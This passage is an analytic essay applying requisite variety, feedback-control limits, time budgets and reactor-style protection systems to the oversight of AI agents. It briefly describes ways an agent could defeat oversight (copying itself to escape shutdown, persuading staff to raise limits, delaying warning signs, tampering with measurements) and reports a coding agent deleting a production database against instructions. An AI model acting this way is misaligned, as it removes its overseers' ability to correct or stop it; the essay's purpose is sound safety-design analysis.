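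2. If different disturbances give different outcomes whenever the response stays the same, then *H*(O|R) ≥ *H*(D|R).
3. So *H*(D) + *H*(R|D) ≤ *H*(R) + *H*(O|R). The right-hand side is the joint entropy of response and outcome, which can't exceed *H*(R) + *H*(O).
4. Subtracting *H*(R) gives *H*(O) ≥ *H*(D) + *H*(R|D) − *H*(R).

If the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, *H*(R|D) is zero and the inequality becomes *H*(O) ≥ *H*(D) − *H*(R), the same subtraction as before.

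Entropy is an average, so rare disasters barely affect it. If one of the 64 disturbances occurs 99% of the time and the others share the remaining 1%, the entropy is only about 0.14 bits. The entropy formula then allows eight responses to remove all the uncertainty, although the count still gives at least eight outcomes. The count is therefore the better measure when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

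### One response for many disturbances

Both forms of the law assume that different disturbances need different responses. Ashby's press photographer, for example, needs a camera with twenty settings because he has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and light. But the assumption fails for Ashby's butler, who is expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry, and the butler needs only two of these, gin for Mrs B and sherry for either man.

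Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If each outcome appears *k* times in every column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log *k*. With 64 disturbances, eight responses and *k* = 8, the minimum is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits, so the overseer may be able to reach a single outcome without extra responses.

In the extreme case, the overseer cuts the power. If an agent runs on one machine and can safely stop, this cancels all 64 disturbances, and would cancel 64 million, as long as the overseer acts before the agent does any damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions are irreversible.

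*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways to control a system. Ashby had already conceded that the law "owes nothing to experiment". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, regards it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These judgements are compatible, because the law holds for every table that satisfies its premise, but we need evidence about a particular agent and its overseer to know whether they fit such a table.

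### Does a regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) later made a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, that making a model of a system is a necessary part of regulating it. If "model" has its ordinary meaning, people can't regulate an AI system well unless they understand how it works.

Conant and Ashby prove a narrower claim. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same system state with two actions that lead to different outcomes, it isn't optimal, because choosing the action with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less varied and so lower their entropy. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. The simplest optimal regulator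 then assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that a regulator could copy the system's state as its action and still count as a model of the system. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state perfectly. A device that cuts the power in every state also counts as a model, because it assigns one action to each state, even though it contains no information about the system.

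Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in its title, since it leaves out optimal regulators that are needlessly complex, an exception Conant and Ashby acknowledged. They prove instead that whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, so this theorem doesn't show that an overseer has to understand an AI system either.

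Wentworth does identify conditions under which a regulator needs a real internal model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, it receives information in stages, it has reason to store as little information as possible, and later information can call for many different decisions. These conditions largely fit a person supervising a general-purpose agent over several days, except that an overseer usually needs only to keep harm within limits, not to make optimal decisions. The theorem therefore gives some reason to think that fine-grained supervision requires understanding, but it doesn't show that preventing a disaster does.

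### The case against human overseers

According to the essay *The Queen's Dilemma*, Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". Under this law, a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. The argument is that people can't regulate an advanced AI system because it can behave in more ways than they can respond.

The second premise is stronger than what Ashby proved. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states it as a theorem: complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment. The paper leaves out the condition that different disturbances need different responses, and without that condition a two-position power switch is a counterexample. An agent that writes emails can produce more messages than anyone could count, but a filter needs only two responses,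 "send" and "hold".

The filter still has to recognise which emails to hold, and the argument has some force here. In Ashby's game the regulator always sees which row the other player has picked, but a real overseer may be unable to tell a harmful email from a harmless one. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about agents in complicated environments, where a wide choice of actions doesn't help an agent that can't tell situations apart. An overseer could avoid the problem by holding every email, but then the agent would be useless. So when an AI system is much more capable than its overseers, failing to recognise when to respond is probably a bigger problem than having too few responses.

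### Narrowing the system or enlarging the overseer

Developers can reduce the number of disturbances by limiting what an agent may do. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, recommends giving each agent access only to the tools it needs and checking every call at a gateway. But Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rules that control a subordinate also reduce its ability to deal with the unexpected. For example, a delivery driver who may never leave the planned route can't get round a closed road.

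An overseer can also ignore differences that don't matter. Ashby's regulator has to keep only a few "essential variables", such as an animal's body temperature, within acceptable limits. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to control where the flock goes without controlling each sheep. For a purchasing agent, the essential variables might be total spending and whether the goods arrive. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a legal condition can be used this way only if somebody can measure it and the measurement feeds a decision rule that can trigger an intervention. A company that wants its agents to "treat customers fairly" would first have to decide what to measure.

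The remaining option is to give the overseer more responses. Telukunta and colleagues write the condition as human variety × gain ≥ agent variety, where the gain comes from tools such as automatic sorting of alerts, summaries and tiers of escalation. In the example of 64 disturbances and eight responses, the gain would have to be at least eight. They want companies to meet the condition at peak load and to block deployment otherwise.

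Extra staff and tools increase an organisation's capacity for oversight more than they increase the capacity of the person at the top. Ashby applied his law to Hitler, who was commonly said to have total control over Germany, and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate the country was "1 man-power, and no more". Officials did the rest and made their own choices. A manager who relies on staff, software or AI overseers likewise depends on how well their choices match what the manager wants.

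### Fleets of agents

Telukunta and colleagues go further and write that unaided human oversight of agent fleets "fails mathematically, not managerially". One of the inequalities they offer in support can't show this, because it is true of every overseer. It requires the overseer's entropy to be at least as large as the information that the overseer's state carries about the agents. Even an overseer whose state never varies satisfies it, because both quantities are then zero.

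They also argue that a fleet's variety grows combinatorially while a person's stays fixed. Twenty agents that can each go wrong in eight ways have 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, combinations of faults. But if the agents don't affect one another, the overseer can treat each one separately and needs only the same eight responses for each. Twenty agents may still be too much work for one person, but that is a problem of workload rather than variety.

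The combinations matter when agents share data and tools, because one agent's mistake can then cause another's. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but two hundred form 19,900. Telukunta and colleagues therefore recommend dividing fleets into isolated groups. Splitting two hundred agents into twenty groups of ten would leave only 900 pairs that could interact. They also warn that the easier a company makes it to deploy agents, the sooner the fleet outgrows its overseers. This is plausible, but their evidence doesn't test the inequality directly, because they didn't compare failure rates between fleets that met it and fleets that didn't. All 35 public deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of their own maturity scale.

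### Disturbances outside the table

Ashby takes the table as given, calling it "the hard external world", but a capable AI system might do things that nobody thought to put in the table. In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt describes a research programme that aims to prove that AI systems that keep learning will produce new effects, some of them both unsafe and impossible to control. Chin and colleagues make the milder claims that designers can't always know in advance what variety a system will face, and that in practice no system can counter every disturbance.

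This objection is stronger against an overseer that has a list of known faults and a fix for each than against one that relies on a firm boundary. If a bank's software limits an agent's payments to $1,000 a day, the agent may invent a new kind of fraud, which adds a row to the table, but it still can't exceed the limit.

A more capable agent might instead change the outcomes already in the table. It might persuade an employee to raise the limit, or copy itself to a second machine so that switching off the first no longer stops it. The overseer would have as many responses as before, but they would no longer work. Ashby's law can't be used to determine whether an agent could do this, which depends on how capable the agent is and how many ways around the boundary its designers have left open.

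An agent that stays within its boundary can still produce new disturbances by combining permitted actions. With 64 commands, it can issue about 10<sup>18</sup> different sequences of ten. An overseer that intervenes after every command must handle 64 possibilities each time, while one that checks only after every tenth command must handle the result of any of those sequences. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* applies the same reasoning to fleets and concludes that a single audit is the wrong kind of control for agents that keep choosing new paths. It presents this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof.

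## How delay and limited information restrict a controller

An overseer that checks an agent less often learns about problems later, and the harm from this delay depends on how each problem changes in the meantime. Some problems stay the same size until somebody deals with them, and others fade. In an unstable system, small deviations grow unless something corrects them. A stick standing upright on a palm is unstable because once it leans a little, gravity makes it lean further.

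### Balancing a stick

A short stick is harder to balance than a long one. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain why with a simple model. If nobody corrects a small lean, it grows in proportion to e<sup>*pt*</sup>, where *t* is the time in seconds and *p* is the growth rate. For a stick much lighter than the arm that holds it,

*p* = √(*g*/*l*)

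where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and *l* is two-thirds of the stick's length. A 1 m stick has a growth rate of about 3.8 per second, so its lean doubles every 0.18 seconds. A 0.2 m stick has a growth rate of about 8.6 per second, and its lean doubles every 0.08 seconds.

The person balancing the stick reacts to what they saw a moment ago. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing and moving. With a delay *d*, the lean grows by a factor of e<sup>*pd*</sup> before any correction takes effect. Leong and Doyle prove that the same number is a floor on how much the person's errors of perception get amplified in the worst case. At some frequency, a 1 mm error in where the person sees the stick makes it move by at least e<sup>*pd*</sup> mm, whatever correction rule the brain applies within their model. The formula gives these floors:

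| Delay | 1 m stick | 0.2 m stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 s | 3.2 | 13 |
| 0.5 s | 6.8 | 73 |

Growth rate and delay are multiplied in the exponent, so the same increase in delay raises the floor much more for the short stick than for the long one. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds roughly doubles the floor for the 1 m stick and multiplies it by more than five for the 0.2 m stick.

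These floors assume that the person watches a point at least two-thirds of the way up the stick. Lower points move less as the stick tips over, so they show the tipping less clearly. If the person can see only a point one-third of the way up the 1 m stick, Leong and Doyle's formula raises the floor from 3.2 to about 18, which is higher than the floor for a 0.2 m stick watched near its tip. Similarly, an overseer with quick reactions could still struggle to keep control if the measurement they track barely changes as a problem grows.

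Leong and Doyle also suggest a test of delay. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand looks more blurred than if you hold it still and shake your head at the same rate. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases. When the head moves, a fast reflex driven by the inner ear steadies the eyes. When only the hand moves, the eyes have to follow it by sight, which is slower.

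### Bode's integral

Delay is one of several limits on feedback. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture on dangerous control systems, the control engineer Gunter Stein (1989) explained a more general limit, which Hendrik Bode had discovered. It concerns a controller's sensitivity, *S*, the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. If *S* is 0.5, feedback halves the effect, and if *S* is 2, feedback doubles it. Sensitivity depends on the frequency of the disturbance. Someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe can correct a slow drift in temperature, but reacting to every quick fluctuation will make the temperature swing more.

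Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of *S* over all frequencies ω:

∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates)

For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable system it is positive, so the deterioration is larger than the improvement. Stein calls the quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but can't get rid of it.

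In the published version of the lecture, Stein (2003) defines a system's available bandwidth as the range of frequencies over which its hardware behaves predictably. All the useful feedback and nearly all the deterioration have to occur within that range. If a designer spreads the deterioration evenly over an available bandwidth Ω, the sensitivity is e<sup>π*p*/Ω</sup>. As with the stick, the growth rate *p* is in the exponent, but here it is divided by the available bandwidth, which limits the controller's speed.

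Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aeroplane with forward-swept wings. At some speeds its growth rate was about 6 per second, which would make flying it by hand like balancing a stick one foot long. Computers flew it, with an available bandwidth of about 40 radians per second. An even spread over that bandwidth would give a sensitivity of e<sup>0.47</sup>, or 1.6. The designers also wanted good control of slow disturbances, which raised the minimum to about 1.75. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees (phase margin measures how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate), but the best design Stein could derive had 35. Several teams looked for an acceptable controller and none found one, so the aeroplane needed an exemption from the rules to fly.

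Stein concludes from this experience that, as a rule of thumb, the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. This means the controller should be able to follow a disturbance that rises and falls about once per doubling time. Nobody has tested this rule on the oversight of AI agents, but it gives an idea of how much faster than the hazard a controller must be to hold an unstable system steady continuously.

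Stein also warns that a controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable system only while the deviation is small. If a deviation *x* grows at the rate *px* and the controller can push back at a rate of at most *U*, the controller can shrink the deviation only while *x* is less than *U*/*p*. Beyond that point, the deviation grows even with the controller at full power. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a fighter whose deviations grew about half as fast as the X-29's, crashed on landing in 1989. Stein cites media reports that blamed the crash on limits to how fast the aircraft's control surfaces could move, which the control software had not handled properly.

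### The data-rate theorem

A controller also needs enough information. Suppose it knows only that some quantity lies within an interval of width *w*, and deviations in this quantity grow by a factor *a* at each step. After one step the interval has width *aw*. Corrections can't narrow it, because pushing the quantity up or down moves the whole interval.

Now the controller receives a message of *R* bits. Such a message can distinguish 2<sup>*R*</sup> possibilities, so at best it identifies which of 2<sup>*R*</sup> equal slices of the interval contains the quantity. The width of the interval is then *aw*/2<sup>*R*</sup>. It shrinks only if 2<sup>*R*</sup> is larger than *a*, or

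*R* > log<sub>2</sub> *a*

This is the data-rate theorem for one variable. If *R* is smaller than log<sub>2</sub> *a*, the uncertainty grows without limit, and no controller can keep the quantity within bounds, however quickly it computes or strongly it acts.

A controller can sometimes work with very little information. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity* gives an example in which a system's deviation from its target grows by half at each step, and a random disturbance then adds or subtracts up to 0.5. The controller learns only whether the deviation is positive, and pushes it by 1.5 in the opposite direction. If the deviation starts between 0 and 2, growth and disturbance take it to somewhere between −0.5 and 3.5, and the push returns it to between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative deviations, so one bit per step keeps the system within 2 of its target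 indefinitely.

That example works only if the disturbance has a firm limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that one bit per step is still enough for any growth factor below 2, even when the disturbances are occasionally enormous. Most messages in the scheme report only the sign of the deviation, but an occasional one reports whether the deviation has left its expected range. If it has, the controller stops pushing and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the deviation again.

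When several quantities are unstable, their information requirements add up, and quantities that settle by themselves add nothing. A controller needs just over three bits per hour for a system with three quantities that double every hour and 10,000 that settle by themselves. Only the growing quantities need continual correction, so an overseer needs far less information than Ashby's law appears to require for such a complicated system. But that information must be about the growing quantities. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same minimum applies to the information that the measurements carry about the unstable quantities. Even a million lines of logs won't help an overseer keep control if they don't reveal the growing deviation.

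### Bits per second and human beings

A deviation that doubles needs one bit per doubling, plus a little more to allow for disturbances. The rate required therefore depends only on the doubling time:

| The deviation doubles every | Information needed (just over) |
|---|---|
| millisecond | 1,000 bits per second |
| 0.08 s (0.2 m stick) | 12 bits per second |
| 0.18 s (1 m stick) | 5.5 bits per second |
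| 10 minutes | 6 bits per hour |
| hour | 1 bit per hour |

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for instance, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is predictable enough that each character carries about one bit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much a person reduces uncertainty about a task's outcome each second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, most of which the figure leaves out.

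Other measurements differ, partly because they count different things. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and cites rates of about 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates about 13 bits per second for conversational English, because listeners can predict much of what comes next from context. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information flow* (2025).

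Whether the right figure is 10 or 45 bits per second hardly matters for oversight. Either rate is far below the 1,000 bits per second needed to control a deviation that doubles every millisecond, and thousands of times more than is needed for one that doubles every hour. A person also can't make up the shortfall by thinking about many things at once. Meister told *Scientific American* that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second.

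Choosing a response takes time too. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the psychologist William Hick's 1952 finding that people's reaction time increases with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds about the same delay. An overseer who acquires more responses to satisfy Ashby's law may therefore take longer to choose one.

### Growth rate and processor speed

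None of these formulas includes processor speed. An agent that copies itself to a new machine every ten minutes, and whose copies do the same, is harder to control than one that makes a thousand read-only database queries a second. The number of copies doubles every ten minutes even if each runs slowly, while the querying agent may have no growing deviation for anyone to correct.

Speed still matters when it changes how fast harm accumulates. If copying depends mainly on computation, a processor twice as fast could halve the time it takes for the number of copies to double. Harm can also accumulate quickly without compounding. An agent that wrongly deletes 100 records a second will have deleted 6,000 after a minute, and if that is the largest loss its owner can tolerate, the overseer has one minute to stop it. Aguirre's slow chief executive should therefore find out which of the company's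 activities can grow out of control, or do lasting damage, during an eight-hour night. Routine filing poses little threat, even if the company gets through 400 hours of it in that time.

### Working out a time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the point where nobody can prevent serious harm any longer. If harm doubles every *D* minutes and becomes intolerable at *K* times its first detectable size, the budget is

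*D* × log<sub>2</sub> *K*

Suppose that harm doubles every 10 minutes and is tolerable until it has grown a thousandfold. That takes about ten doublings, so an overseer has about 100 minutes to act. An overseer who needs 60 minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it will act when the harm has grown 64-fold, with about 40 minutes to spare. If the harm doubles every five minutes, the overseer has only about 50 minutes, and the same response comes too late, after the harm has grown about 4,000-fold. The shortest doubling time that a 60-minute response can handle is about six minutes.

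Some improvements give the overseer much more time than others. In the first example, enabling the organisation to tolerate ten times as much harm adds only 33 minutes, because harm grows tenfold in a little over three doublings. Halving the growth rate adds 100 minutes. Poor detection reduces the time left to respond. If the alarm sounds only when harm has reached 32 times its first detectable size, five doublings have passed and half of the available time is gone. The available time must also cover the slowest response that the overseer can plausibly expect, such as one on a holiday weekend, because a team that averages 60 minutes will sometimes take much longer.

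The calculation assumes that the response works as soon as it arrives, but Stein's point about limited strength applies here too. Suppose an agent copies itself and the number of copies doubles every ten minutes. After 60 minutes there are 64 copies, which together produce about 4.4 new ones a minute. A team that starts then and can shut down five copies a minute will get rid of them all in about half an hour. If it can shut down only four a minute, it will never catch up, even though it started well within the 100-minute budget.

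Sometimes a controller has no time to intervene. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The first visible sign of such a deletion may be the deletion itself. A faster response would not help then, so the owner has to rely on permissions that block the action or on a backup.

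### Errors, failed commands and cleverer controllers

The minimum rates in the data-rate theorem apply only if every message arrives correctly. Sahai and Mitter show that a high enough average rate is not enough over an unreliable channel. A receiver in ordinary communication can wait to correct a mistake, but in an unstable system the effects of the mistake grow during the wait. The chance that a mistake is still uncorrected must fall over time fast enough to outweigh that growth. A monitoring system that is accurate on average but sometimes stays wrong for a long time may therefore be unsuitable for a fast-growing hazard.

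Commands can fail too. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) derive a limit, also in bits, on the growth that a controller can counteract when it sees everything but can't be sure what effect its actions will have. By their formula, a command that has a 75% chance of removing the deviation completely, and otherwise does nothing, has a capacity of one bit per attempt if the aim is to keep the average squared deviation bounded. The deviation must then grow by less than a factor of two between attempts. If it triples, it becomes so large during rare runs of failures that the average squared deviation grows without limit, even though most attempts succeed.

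A more intelligent controller can't escape such limits by reasoning better about the same information. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) proves a bound for any controller that acts on past observations, including one that uses machine learning. The typical size of the error can't fall below a level set by how unpredictable each new disturbance is, given the earlier ones. For independent, normally distributed disturbances, that level is their standard deviation. But the proof assumes that the controller gets no advance notice of disturbances. An overseer would get some notice if the agent had to submit its plans before acting and did so honestly.

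### How far the analogy with AI goes

These results are theorems about mathematical models, including models of sticks and aeroplanes, and most of them assume that the equations are known. Engineers could measure the X-29's growth rate of 6 per second, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI agent in a company's network. The rate probably isn't constant, because the agent's errors may compound on one task and cancel out on another. The thousandfold limit in the time-budget example is equally hard to define for harms such as a leak of private data. The formulas also assume exponential growth, but real growth slows when an agent runs out of machines to copy itself to or money to spend.

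The more serious difference is that an agent, unlike a stick, can plan. An agent working against its overseer could delay the first detectable sign of trouble, act when responses are slow, or interfere with the measurements. Each of these uses up time that the calculation treats as available, so a hazard that seems to leave plenty of time to respond could leave almost none.

The model's results apply to AI more reliably when they show that control is impossible than when they suggest that it is safe. A person can't control a deviation that doubles every millisecond, whether the cause is a mechanical fault or a hostile agent. But a time budget of 100 minutes is good evidence of safety only if the hazard behaves as the model assumes. AI agents can also be easier to oversee than the model suggests. Many can be paused without harm, whereas an aeroplane needs constant control until it lands. A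 well-designed agent may also correct many of its own errors, in which case the deviations shrink and the overseer needs far less information.

### Control-theoretic models of AI agents

Two papers from 2026 try to fit control theory more closely to AI agents. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) considers an agent that directly controls a physical system, such as a vehicle. It ranks agents by what they may change while running. At the lowest of five levels, the agent follows a fixed rule. Higher levels let it adjust its parameters, switch between strategies or tools, rearrange its workflow and, at the top, revise its goals.

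Eslami and Yu's main result is a "stability budget". If the agent changed nothing and reacted without delay, deviations would die away at some rate γ. Delay, adjustment of parameters, switching, rearrangement and revision of goals each use up part of that rate. The system is certain to be stable as long as the total stays below γ. An agent that takes longer to reason or to call a tool must therefore switch strategies less often. One simulation used two strategies that were each stable alone but could make the system unstable if the agent alternated between them too quickly. Without delay, the theory required an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. If delay used up half of γ, the required time would double to 2.6 seconds.

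An agent could therefore always choose the strategy that looks best and still lose control of the vehicle by switching too often. It is less clear how useful the budget will be in practice. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary quantities are hard to determine for large language models. They also acknowledge that the condition is conservative, so a system that exceeds the budget may still be stable. The analysis covers only one agent. If different agents controlled the different terms, none could check the total alone.

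Yan and colleagues consider when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand the work back. They start from the idea that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misdiagnose the confusing result. Errors would multiply, much as the stick's lean grows, if each caused more than one further error on average, while clusters would eventually die out if each caused fewer than one.

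Yan and colleagues examined two archives of agents' work to see whether past errors help predict later ones. One contained 163 coding sessions, and the other contained 950 runs of multi-step tasks, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. In both, a model that used earlier incidents predicted new ones better than a model that didn't. This supports the idea that errors cluster, but it doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task could produce several. Yan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and the error labels in the coding sessions as provisional.

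They then trained a supervising program in a simulation where checking the agent's work makes further errors less likely. The program chose how carefully to check and how urgently to switch between human and AI control. It did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. When the AI started in charge, the human was in control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered further errors at half the standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. With the AI again starting in charge, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7% and increased incidents. The program accepted more incidents because its objective weighed them against cost, so a company that used a similar rule would also get less human control whenever staff became more expensive.

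The simulation by Yan and colleagues leaves out detection delay, although delay is central to the rest of this subject. It assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, and they note that a delay would let incidents accumulate before anyone took over. The supervisor also can't choose exactly when to take over. It sets only the average wait, and the actual wait is random. With an average wait of ten minutes, there is a 5% chance that the AI is still in charge after half an hour. They write that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include.

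## Automatic protection systems that act before people can

Some hazards cause serious harm within seconds, before a person can intervene. Engineers leave the first response to a protection system, an automatic device that moves a process to a safe state when a measured quantity crosses a limit. In a safe state, the process can be left alone without causing harm. People still exercise control, but they do it beforehand by choosing the limit and the response. The protection systems in nuclear reactors are a well-documented example.

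### How a reactor trip works

Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor's chain reaction going. In a pressurised-water reactor, electric drives hold the rods above the core, and a "trip" cuts power to the drives so that the rods fall into the core. A training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009), describes what happens when pressure in the cooling system rises too high.

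1. Each of four separate channels has its own pressure sensor.
2. An electronic switch in each channel compares the reading with a limit, 2,385 pounds per square inch in the manual's example, and turns its output off if the reading exceeds that.
3. When any two of the four outputs are off, logic circuits cut the current that keeps the trip breakers closed.
4. The breakers open, the drives lose power and the rods fall.

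The NRC's operating limits for the Cook nuclear plant in Michigan require each control rod to drop in at most 2.4 seconds from its highest position to the dashpot, which cushions the end of the fall. Because the rods need power to stay up, a loss of power in the protection system also shuts the reactor down.

Another NRC manual, *Reactor Protection System* (2008), explains why designers use four channels and require two to agree. A single sensor might fail and miss a real hazard. With two sensors, either of which can trip the reactor, a false reading from one causes a needless shutdown. Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and a 1% chance of giving a false signal, and that the channels fail independently:

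| Channels that must agree | Missed hazards per million | False trips per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 of 2 | 100 | 19,900 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 592 |

The fourth channel also makes testing easier. Technicians can take one channel out of service, and the other three still work as a two-out-of-three system.

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns in a consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) that duplicate equipment gives no protection against a design error, a software error or a large fire that affects every copy at once. Designers therefore also measure different quantities, such as pressure, coolant flow and reactor power. Some trips respond to an early sign of trouble. In the design that the 2008 manual describes, the reactor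 trips when the turbine does, well before the pressure reaches its own limit.

In that design, the limit on reactor power is set about ten percentage points above the current power, up to a maximum of 106.5%. The limit drops automatically when power falls, but an operator has to press a button to raise it when power rises. A reactor running steadily at 40% therefore trips at about 50% if its power suddenly surges.

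### The first 30 minutes

Dropping a reactor's control rods stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. British regulators expect automatic systems to handle the early stage of a fault. The time these systems keep the plant safe before anyone has to act is called the grace period. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), quotes the rule that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes".

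Regulators measure the time allowed for operators to act from different starting points. When analysing operators' responses, the guide counts from when the plant's signals show that a safety action is needed. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that started the problem, and ONR's 2026 draft counts from the fault. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

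Nobody arrived at 30 minutes by measuring how fast operators work. ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The rule makes designers install enough automatic capacity to get through that period. It also affects how they calculate the time available. If operators need *P* minutes to diagnose a fault and *E* minutes to carry out the response, the plant must be able to wait for

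max(30, *P*) + *E*

minutes. With 20 minutes for diagnosis and 10 for action, that comes to 40 minutes, because the designer may not take credit for the fast diagnosis. With 45 minutes for diagnosis it comes to 55.

During the grace period, operators may start a safety system early or step in if one fails, but they must not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver may be able to respond in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls, few things can go wrong, and the right action is always to stop the crane.

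The same 30-minute figure appears in work on AI agents, but there it is how long people may be unaware of a problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company supervises its own coding agents. One of the paper's concerns is a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that wrongly deleted 100 records a second would delete 180,000 in that time, unless some other control stopped it first.

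### A simple backup for a complicated controller

A protection system can shut down a reactor, but an aeroplane in flight needs something to keep flying it. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex for cases like this. It has a complicated main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple, fully verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because the safeguards work while the system runs.

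The monitor has to switch control to the backup while the backup can still recover, which is usually well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. But if the monitor checks only every half second, the main controller might accelerate until the next check. The robot would cover 1.125 metres in that time, reach 2.5 metres per second, and need another 3.125 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore order braking when the wall is 4.25 metres away.

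An unstable system also sets a minimum rate of checking. As Stein's analysis of aircraft implies, a backup that can push back at a rate *U* can recover only while the deviation is below *U*/*p*, where *p* is the growth rate. In the worst case the main controller pushes equally hard in the wrong direction until the next check, a time τ later. The backup must then take over if the deviation has reached

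(*U*/*p*) × (2e<sup>−*p*τ</sup> − 1)

If deviations double every ten minutes and the monitor checks every minute, it can safely leave the main controller in charge up to 87% of the recoverable limit. With a check every five minutes, the figure is 41%. With a check every ten minutes, or once per doubling time, it is zero, so the monitor can never safely leave the main controller in charge.

This design is attractive for AI because the safety proof covers the backup, the monitor and the process they control, and requires no assumptions about how the main controller chooses its actions. The main controller could therefore be a neural network that nobody understands, and engineers don't have to certify an arbitrary program. But they must know how the controlled process behaves, including the worst that the main controller can do to it between checks. They know this for a robot's brakes, but much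 less well for a company's computer network.

Designers can sometimes define the recoverable set without equations. For example, a database is recoverable as long as an intact, recent copy exists somewhere the agent can't reach. A monitor could block any large deletion unless such a copy exists. This would limit the damage in cases like the Replit agent's deletion of a production database.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

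The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. In this system, a human pilot takes the place of the unverified main controller. Software compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain, and keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that escape path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then hands control back to the pilot.

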